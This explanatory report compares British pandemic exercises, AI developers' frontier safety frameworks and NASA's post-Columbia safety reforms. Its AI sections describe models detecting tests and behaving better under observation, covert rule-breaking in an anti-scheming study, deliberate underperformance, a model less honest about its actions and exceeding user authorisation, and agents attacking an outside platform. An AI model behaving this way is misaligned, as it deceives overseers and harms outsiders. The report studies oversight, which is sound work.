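The organisers of Cygnus had mock journalists publish stories during the exercise, but they could not reproduce round-the-clock news coverage or a frightened public. On the first day, health officials considered "population-based triage", which meant rationing hospital care according to patients' chances of benefiting, but they had no plan for explaining this to the public. When a mock article accused health chiefs of "dangerous naivety", Public Health England repeated its earlier message. The observers could see that this was a poor answer, but not how real patients and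 their families would have reacted.

Some of the scenario's numbers were guesses too. The organisers told players to assume that 30 to 35% of staff would be absent at any one time. Health service players thought the figure might be 40%, because parents would stay at home with their children, and the Department for Work and Pensions planned for 50%. The exercise revealed this disagreement but could not show which figure was right.

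Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums took part in the pandemic exercise, so there were enough specialists for all of them. Public Health England's emergency managers attended the local meetings but warned that they could not do so in a real pandemic, when every forum would need them. When the Army tried out its new division in 1962, units borrowed equipment from one another, which similarly hid shortages.

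Several organisations also used Cygnus to try out plans that were newly written or still in draft. This was useful, but staff had not trained on these plans, so a poor result did not necessarily mean that the plan was flawed.

### From findings to recommendations

Public Health England, which ran Cygnus for the health department, finished its report in July 2017, nine months after the exercise. Both the agency and the department had also been players, although the ministerial statement of 2020 called the report independent. The report was still fairly candid, and criticised the agency's own messages to the public. In the United States, the National Academies point out that no standard method exists for writing such reports, and that worries about legal liability can make them less frank.

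Some recommendations were too vague for anyone to tell when they had been met. The lesson on triage, for example, began, "Further work is required to inform consideration of the issues". The clearest practical success from Cygnus came from a more specific suggestion in the report, to prepare emergency legislation. Officials drafted a pandemic influenza bill, which the government had ready to adapt in 2020.

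Exercise Alice produced 12 actions, including a test for MERS with a plan to expand capacity, a briefing on South Korea, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. According to Hallett, nobody was assigned to carry them out. The health department partly completed some, but never produced the briefing or the quarantine plan.

Officials also kept the findings from people who could have used them. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another body went to court. It did not hear of Alice until autumn 2022. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing about the possible need for quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

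### Follow-up

In February 2017 a committee of ministers met for the last time, to discuss pandemic influenza. The ministers asked for a new board to oversee improvements. The minutes do not mention the main finding of Cygnus, that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic.

The board planned to finish its work by early 2018 but fell about two years behind. It did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when the government was moving staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. A board can still reassure a minister, as a fantasy document can reassure the public. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring, "because there was a structure, a resourced structure to make it happen".

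Hallett thinks the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer. Ministers also told her that Yellowhammer had helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy and had learned more about its medical supply chains. Moving people from planning for a possible pandemic to planning for a departure with a fixed date was easy to defend at the time. But some other task will nearly always be more urgent than a pandemic that has not started. The Inquiry heard that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had made the Cabinet Office change its priorities.

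In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete, so Britain had probably carried out eight at most when COVID-19 arrived earlier that year. Scotland had done better, with eight incomplete. The UK government's *Annex A* nevertheless states that actions on all 22 "have been taken forward". Both accounts can be true, because officials can work on an action for years without completing it.

The published accounts cited here contain no comparable count for Crimson Contagion. HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the exercise's lessons. But the final version of HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, after American health officials had learned of the outbreak in China on 30 December. In the few months after the exercise, officials could have clarified who was in charge,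 but they could hardly have obtained and spent new funds from Congress. The majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) made the more serious charge that experts had been warning about gaps in planning for decades.

### Where most was lost

British exercises had also been giving the same warnings for years, as examples from the Inquiry's report show:

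| Exercise | Disease | What it raised | Position when COVID-19 arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipshape, 2003 | SARS | Contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, care homes | No system for tracing contacts on a mass scale |
| Ebola surge exercise, 2015 | Ebola | Difficulty of treating several patients at once | Eight beds in new specialist centres for airborne diseases in England |
| Alice, 2016 | MERS | Expandable testing, quarantine, lessons from South Korea | Testing designed for small numbers; no quarantine plan |
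| Cygnus, 2016 | Influenza | Too little spare capacity in hospitals and social care | Surge planning incomplete |

An invented example shows why follow-up matters. Suppose a country's plans have 20 serious gaps, and an exercise covers 12 of them, of which the players discover ten. If officials complete eight of every 22 lessons, as they did after Cygnus, they will close about four gaps. A better scenario that covered all 20 would close about six, if the rates of discovery and completion stayed the same. Carrying out every recommendation from the original exercise would close ten. This treats all gaps as equally serious, but the ones a scenario leaves out may be the worst.

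That was partly true of Cygnus. Officials could have implemented all 22 lessons and still had no way to test hundreds of thousands of people. But Shipshape and Alice had already raised testing, tracing or quarantine, so by 2016 the government did not need another exercise to discover these gaps. In Britain, at least, poor follow-up weakened preparedness more than the limits of the exercises did. Hallett similarly concludes that the country would have been far better prepared if it had acted on what it already knew.

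After its MERS outbreak, South Korea did add isolation beds and build a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it began finding and isolating COVID-19 cases early. The two countries differed in many other ways, so South Korea's early success cannot be credited to preparation alone. South Korea had also suffered a real outbreak, whereas Britain had only simulated one, and a real emergency probably creates more pressure to spend money than even a very good exercise.

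### Discovering gaps and practising skills

An exercise can give people practice and reveal gaps, such as a missing stockpile or unclear authority. A single trial can be enough to prove that a gap exists. During Cygnus, the health authorities in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland complained that England had released shared medicines without fully consulting them, which showed that the rules for such decisions were unclear.

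Skills fade and people leave, so an organisation has to repeat exercises for practice, even if they reveal nothing new. Cygnus showed that some local services relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and that this knowledge was disappearing.

Neither benefit shows that a plan will work. Even 12 successful exercises in a row would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%, by the method behind the rule of three, and that assumes the exercises resemble the real event. Practice can also do harm if people learn a routine that suits the scenario and then follow it in a different emergency.

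The best argument for exercises is that they can reveal faults that nobody would notice by reading the plans one at a time. In Exercise Cygnus, hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but the local authorities taking part doubted that social care could take so many people. The exercise revealed this conflict more than three years before COVID-19, without harming any patients.

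The exercise also took little staff time. If all 950 people had worked on it for three full days, the total would have been 2,850 working days, plus preparation. People who meet in an exercise also know whom to call in an emergency and what that person can do. One participant in Cygnus said that agencies had cooperated very well, and that people outside the health service now understood how a pandemic would affect them. Hallett accepts that exercises are costly and distract ministers from urgent work, but still wants more of them.

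### What the Inquiry wanted reorganised

Hallett concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", and that the bodies responsible for emergency planning were "labyrinthine in their complexity". Each kind of emergency had a lead department, which for pandemics was the health department. That made sense for treating patients, but a pandemic also closes schools, borders and businesses. Hallett wanted to abolish this arrangement and give each of the UK's four governments a single committee of senior ministers, under its leader or deputy leader, and a single group of officials to carry out the committee's policy.

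She also wanted planners to consider a range of scenarios for each danger instead of relying on one "reasonable worst case", and to consider what a government could do to prevent or limit an emergency. Outside "red teams" would challenge the plans, and a new independent body would advise on them. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, told the Inquiry that he should have asked whether the experts had "asked the right questions", a check he thought an amateur could make.

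Hallett recommended a national pandemic rehearsal at least every three years, covering the first outbreak through several waves. The governments would publish the findings within three months and, within six, an action plan stating who would take each step. They would also report to their parliaments on their preparations at least every three years. These rules address what went wrong after the Alice and Cygnus exercises, but Hallett had the benefit of hindsight. Officials in 2018 had a long list of possible emergencies and did not know which warnings would turn out to matter.

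### The response and Exercise Pegasus

In July 2024, the month Hallett's report came out, the UK government announced a review of national resilience and the prime minister set up a National Security Council committee on resilience. In its June 2025 progress report, the government marked Hallett's recommendation for a simpler structure as "closed" (UK government, 2025). The new committee is a real change, but the earlier committee of ministers stopped meeting, and it will take some years to see whether this one keeps meeting when other business seems more urgent.

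The Inquiry's second main report, in November 2025, returned to the choice of scenario. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), which reproduces part of a summary, gives the report's first lesson as planning for several scenarios, and for the short and long term at once. The UK government promised in its March 2026 reply to record progress on a public dashboard. This should make unfinished work harder to hide, provided the dashboard distinguishes completed actions from those that officials have only started.

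Britain held its next national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. Under Hallett's timetable, its findings were due to be public by spring 2026 and an action plan by the summer. The number of those actions the government completes will be the most useful figure, but it will only be available later. The Inquiry made the same count for Cygnus.

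## How AI developers write rules for dangers they have not yet seen

Unlike pandemic planners, who could study earlier pandemics, AI developers have to write safety rules for models they have not built, with abilities that no model has had before. When the American company Anthropic published its first rules of this kind, in September 2023, language models did little except chat. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and take long series of actions on their own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post explaining a major revision, describes the rules as an attempt to deal with risks that are absent when the company writes the rules but could emerge rapidly.

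Such a document is called a frontier safety framework, "frontier" being the industry's word for the most capable models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted one, including Anthropic's main rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish something similar.

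### From a danger to a safeguard

A developer first names a danger, for example that a model might help someone with little training make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it considers a model dangerous without extra protection. Its staff test new models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add stronger safeguards before releasing the model or, at some thresholds, before training it further.

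The safeguards against biological misuse include classifiers, separate programs that read users' questions and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. They also include better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief with the weights can run the model without the classifiers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the early frameworks also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards were not good enough.

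This arrangement requires the developer to find out what the model can do, but not to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, as Rasmussen tried to do for reactors. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies have taken this decision for themselves. They contrast the companies with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis. Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, a figure he took from the risks people accept in everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and society should decide whether to accept it.

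### How the rules have changed

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the company could not yet say what safeguards more powerful models would need.

After a year, Anthropic checked how well it had followed its own rules and found several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step. The policy had also required tests that would give warning well before a model reached a threshold, with a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in the scale of training. In one field the tests were not designed to do this, and Anthropic admitted that it could not make such predictions with confidence using its techniques. It judged that none of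 the lapses had created more than minimal risk.

| Version | Main change | Reason in Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safety levels tied to capability thresholds | New risks could emerge quickly |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three; more flexible rules | Rushed tests were worse tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; threshold for automating AI research split in two | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
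| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | None given in the summary, which calls the change minor |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Roadmaps and risk reports; pause commitment loosened | Some safeguards need the whole industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; statement that Anthropic may still pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trustees may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None given in the summary |
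| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely |

Version 3.4 followed on 8 July 2026, the ninth version in under three years, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Some of the changes corrected real mistakes, while others made the rule match what the company could already do. The timing of version 2.2 raises the suspicion that it was one of the latter, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it put its ASL-3 safeguards into use.

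OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company promised to test for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power used in training doubled, and to score each model with and without its safeguards. Anthropic set its interval at a fourfold increase. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred the shorter interval because researchers had already seen one important ability emerge fully over a fivefold increase, so another might appear between two of Anthropic's tests.

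OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, seeking clearer criteria and a sharper focus, and reduced it to two thresholds. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open up new ones. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. The revision kept three tracked categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and moved persuasion out of the framework.

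OpenAI's Preparedness Framework now requires a risk to be measurable, among other criteria, before it can be tracked. This is sensible for a procedure that depends on tests, but it gives less weight to the hazards that are hardest to test. OpenAI put models that deliberately underperform, or that undermine their own safeguards, on a secondary list for further research. Yet a model that underperforms on purpose could make the tests in all three tracked categories misleading. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2026 it added a separate document explaining how its practices meet new laws, and OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

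Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The first revision gave more specific recommendations for protecting model weights and addressed the risk of a model deliberately deceiving its developers. The second added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and extended safety reviews to some models that the company uses only internally. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from 2025, describes how the company sets alert thresholds for its tests and how internal councils review the response plan when a model reaches one.

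### Version 3.0 and the pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean the company would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments that the danger was real. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards for higher levels may also be impossible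 for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, but says it is "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old rules gave it a motive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. It could have solved the problem by defining ASL-4 so loosely that compliance was easy, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

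The new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to the ASL-3 safeguards, but protection against theft by states is now a recommendation to the industry. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report explaining how its models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to one another, and why it decided to go ahead. The reports also cover models used only inside the company, if they add significant risk.

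Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the revision but later came round to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they point out that the old commitment had an escape clause. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, while the second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep.

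They still have serious objections. A broken promise to pause would have attracted attention from the public and perhaps regulators, but a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway will not. Other companies copied Anthropic's framework and may now copy its retreat without adopting the reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports, and it must seek outside review only in narrow circumstances. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) makes the more personal charge that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

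Both sides have a point. As a forecast of what Anthropic would do, the commitment was probably never accurate, and little was lost in dropping it. But it also let employees and outsiders accuse the company of breaking its word, and a nonbinding goal gives them weaker grounds to do so. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that it had met two of the roadmap's goals, one of which was to launch ambitious security research. A launch is easy to verify but is little evidence that the research will succeed. The British government could similarly say that it had "taken forward" every lesson of Exercise Cygnus. Anthropic did then replace the goal with more detailed ones.

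Before the revision, a model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic would have required a written case that the company had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling it out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. In the revision two weeks later, Anthropic dropped this threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

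To its credit, Anthropic had disclosed the problem first and had published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. But the new threshold is not much easier to apply. In November 2026, after examining Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Anthropic's threshold sounds similar, but it concerns AI capabilities as a whole and uses a different base period, so reasonable people could disagree about whether METR's estimate meant that a model had crossed it.

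### What a test result leaves open

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked for it in the wrong way. A prompt that tells the model to plan first, or a program that runs it 50 times and keeps the best answer, can turn a failure into a success. Developers call drawing out a model's abilities in this way elicitation. Anthropic's lapse over step-by-step reasoning in 2024 was a failure of elicitation, although the company thought it unlikely to have changed the results much. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which discusses the company's first framework, Mowshowitz observed that no team of testers can draw out everything that millions of internet users will find after release, and concluded that developers should set their thresholds low enough to allow for what testers miss.

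Better tests, such as large trials in real laboratories, take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic supported one such trial to learn whether its models helped people with biological work, but the results were still ambiguous.

Some faults appear only when a model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model trained for long tasks misbehaved during limited use by staff in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests and added safeguards before restoring access for some users. The case is good evidence that trying a model with a few employees first is worthwhile, but this usual process of finding and fixing failures cannot help if the first failure is catastrophic.

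Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They put OpenAI's models in more than 180 artificial situations that allowed covert action, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. They then trained the models to reason about written principles against deception before acting. In the o3 model, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%.

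However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test, and the researchers showed experimentally that this belief made covert action less common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models becoming better at spotting tests. The researchers designed the artificial situations to provoke misbehaviour, so neither percentage estimates how often o3 deceived ordinary users. But the experiment shows that a low rate in a test can understate how often a model would misbehave outside it.

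Anthropic wanted a buffer in its first policy because developers cannot test a model that does not exist yet. For the same reason, it mattered that nobody could calculate the buffer.

### Acting when nobody can rule the danger out

Tests leave much uncertain, so developers have to decide how to act before they have proof. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, they apply the safeguards for a threshold once they can no longer rule out that a model has reached it.

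In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI defined High capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it treated the system as High anyway and switched on the corresponding safeguards. Nobody is likely to learn whether this was a false alarm, because safeguards that work would also prevent the misuse that would show the danger was real.

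On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, might have reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. Because the Critical level requires safeguards during development, OpenAI had to act before release. It imposed its strictest security rules on all work with Astra and on other cyber-related work, and a significant number of training runs and tests stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems. On 1 September, according to the company's post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. It then released the model with its most dangerous cyber abilities restricted. The precaution looks justified, at least by OpenAI's own later judgement, and it put protections in place 25 days earlier than if the company had waited for certainty.

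However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the higher standards required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. The expanded monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. False alarms can also delay safety research, which needs the same models, and prevent legitimate biologists and security engineers from getting answers. If false alarms are frequent, people may stop taking alarms seriously. But the harm from a missed danger may be impossible to undo, since a company cannot recall stolen weights. Models can also harm outsiders before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

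An invented example shows how these costs interact with the quality of a test. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before testing, that a new model has a dangerous ability.

| Test and result | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 20% |
| Fails a test that detects the ability 70% of the time | 7% |
| Fails a test that detects it 95% of the time | 1.2% |
| Passes an easy test that 80% of harmless models also pass | 24% |

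The second row assumes that harmless models always pass. Dangerous models that pass make up 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 of all cases, and harmless models make up 0.8. The share of passing models that are dangerous is therefore 0.06 / 0.86, or 7%. The last row is Anthropic's zone of ambiguity, in which a pass hardly changes the estimated chance that a model is dangerous.

Suppose the safeguards impose a burden of 1 unit and would prevent 50 units of harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth applying whenever the chance of danger is above 2%, so the developer should apply them after the weaker test but not after the stronger one. If the burden is 10 units, as it might be for a long pause, the safeguards are worth applying only when the chance is above 20%. This is probably why the rule worked well at ASL-3, where Anthropic found the safeguards manageable, and less well at the higher levels.

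The company also bears the whole cost of the safeguards but only part of the harm. If it would bear 5 of the 50 units of harm, its break-even point for the cheap safeguards is 20%, ten times society's. This gives the company a reason to conclude, under the "cannot rule out" rule, that it can rule out the danger.

### Safety cases for training runs

A developer can write a safety case, which argues directly that its system is safe enough, instead of listing dangers and testing for each. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it for AI on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Safety cases move the burden of proof, because a developer that finds no evidence of a danger still has to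 explain why it would have found some if the danger existed.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for applying the idea to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. They do not cover how a model is used after training, inside or outside the company. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, a team should submit a written safety case before training starts, and several senior managers should review it, each with the power to veto the run. The executives responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

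The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the safety argument should rest on. Trainers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating by checking the tasks for loopholes and penalising models that exploit them. They should measure how often a model recognises a test, and stop training if that rate reaches a set level. The automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, a model could earn rewards by making its reasoning look innocent, and the people watching for bad intentions would lose their best evidence. The rest of the argument concerns containment, which limits what a model can reach, and monitoring, which alerts staff when it misbehaves.

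OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. It attributes the difficulty to the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This is plausible, because a reactor engineer writes a case for a fixed design whose pumps and valves have failure records, while OpenAI would be writing about a model that changes throughout training and may acquire abilities that nobody intended. A weak safety argument is still weak, however, even when a stronger one is hard to make. Khlaaf and Myers West had complained in 2025 that the AI industry was using terms such as "safety case" without their engineering meaning. OpenAI's caveat answers part of that complaint, since the company does not claim to meet the older industries' standard, but it still benefits from using their vocabulary.

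When the guidelines appeared, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models and was still putting the guidelines into practice. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that they would be enough but thought that full adoption would leave the industry far ahead of where it was. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

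There is some evidence that OpenAI acts on its tests. In late September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. The company therefore also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, which makes the cancellation weaker evidence about safety rules. A better test would be a decision about a model that customers want but that has a poor safety case.

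### Pacing and limits

By the autumn of 2026 the leaders of both companies were arguing that one developer's rules could not solve the problem. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development, industry-wide coordination and outside evaluators within the companies. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported him, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for continued rapid development.

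On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first, but that companies should slow down enough to proceed safely. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would delay it further if its safety work was not ready. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him calling six weeks "substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued, which made the delay less disruptive. Version 3.0 did not require the delay, so the decision counts against the fear that Anthropic would never slow down without its old commitment.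 But Anthropic was still using the discretion that the critics disliked.

Amodei wants much of this in law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese account, sets out his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

- They would assess risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
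- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- After a large gain in capability, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- The authorities could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities.

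The waiting period is the most novel of these. It addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems without human involvement, each faster than the last. A wait would give researchers time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research. OpenAI had already said in September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they could do so safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It added that such self-improvement was not happening yet.

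A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They gave preserving human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable "superintelligence" becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), their first principle is that the industry should limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Their second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system that faithfully followed human intentions could escape human control if people could no longer understand it.

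They would base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of p₁, the following one p₂, and so on for N words, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three successive words has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower figure means better prediction. (In practice models predict pieces of words.)

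Perplexity is useful in rules about models that do not exist yet because developers can often forecast it from smaller models before a training run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Nobody can forecast as well whether a model will be able to break into a bank. But a model can become more dangerous without predicting text any better. Infocom, a Greek news site citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI published its models' scores over time, but outsiders cannot check them because it calculated them with internal software.

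OpenAI suggested that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, because it had found that more capable models are harder to monitor. It left open where the thresholds should lie, who would enforce them and what governments should do. The education technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That description is fair, because the proposal gives no number and names no enforcer, though Altman himself said that it was a high-level idea and the details would matter a lot. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that the company wanted common standards partly because its own pause in September had made it lose ground to competitors. Anthropic had given much the same reason in February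 for loosening its promise to pause.

Amodei's proposal is more definite, since a regulator can check whether a company waited 60 days. But a wait of 60 or 90 days may not be long enough. Anthropic's biology trial took so long that stronger models arrived before it ended, and researchers looking for a danger they have not yet thought of may need even longer.

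## How AI developers have reorganised the people who judge and stop risky work

An AI developer's thresholds and safety cases have little effect unless somebody can enforce them against colleagues who want to release a model. That person may work in a separate safety body or inside a team that builds models. A separate body can refuse a release without harming its own project, but it may hear of problems late. Safety staff inside the team hear of them early, but they answer to managers with deadlines. NASA faced the same choice after it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

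### What the Columbia board found

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam fell off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for satellite pictures of the damage, but managers cancelled the request. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven crew. The investigating board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam", a finding quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

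Schedule pressure was part of the trouble. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA headquarters wanted to finish a stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. In October 2002, a large piece of foam had come off another shuttle's tank and hit a booster. Managers did not class this as a serious anomaly; doing so might have delayed later launches. Two more shuttles, the second of them Columbia, took off before anyone had explained the foam loss.

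NASA had assured the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop work at the "mere glimmer of a problem". But the board found, in the chapter of its report titled *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, that safety staff had often accepted critical risks without an analysis to justify the decision, even when they had the tools to do one. Much of their funding also came from the shuttle programme, whose managers they were checking.

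The board made 29 recommendations and wanted 15 in place before the next flight, the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported. One was for an independent engineering authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The programme would keep its own engineers but could no longer grant itself waivers.

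NASA set up independent engineering capacity, and the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2005. According to BTW Media, an outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations. Discovery then shed another large piece of foam, from a different part of the tank, and NASA again stopped shuttle flights to redesign the tank.

The shuttle flew 22 times between Discovery's return and its retirement in 2011 without losing another crew. This is weak evidence that the reorganisation worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two in three chance of completing 22 more safely.

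### Getting used to warnings

The board recruited the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had studied the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. A rubber seal in one of the shuttle's boosters failed on a cold morning. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the seals, and some had argued against the launch the night before.

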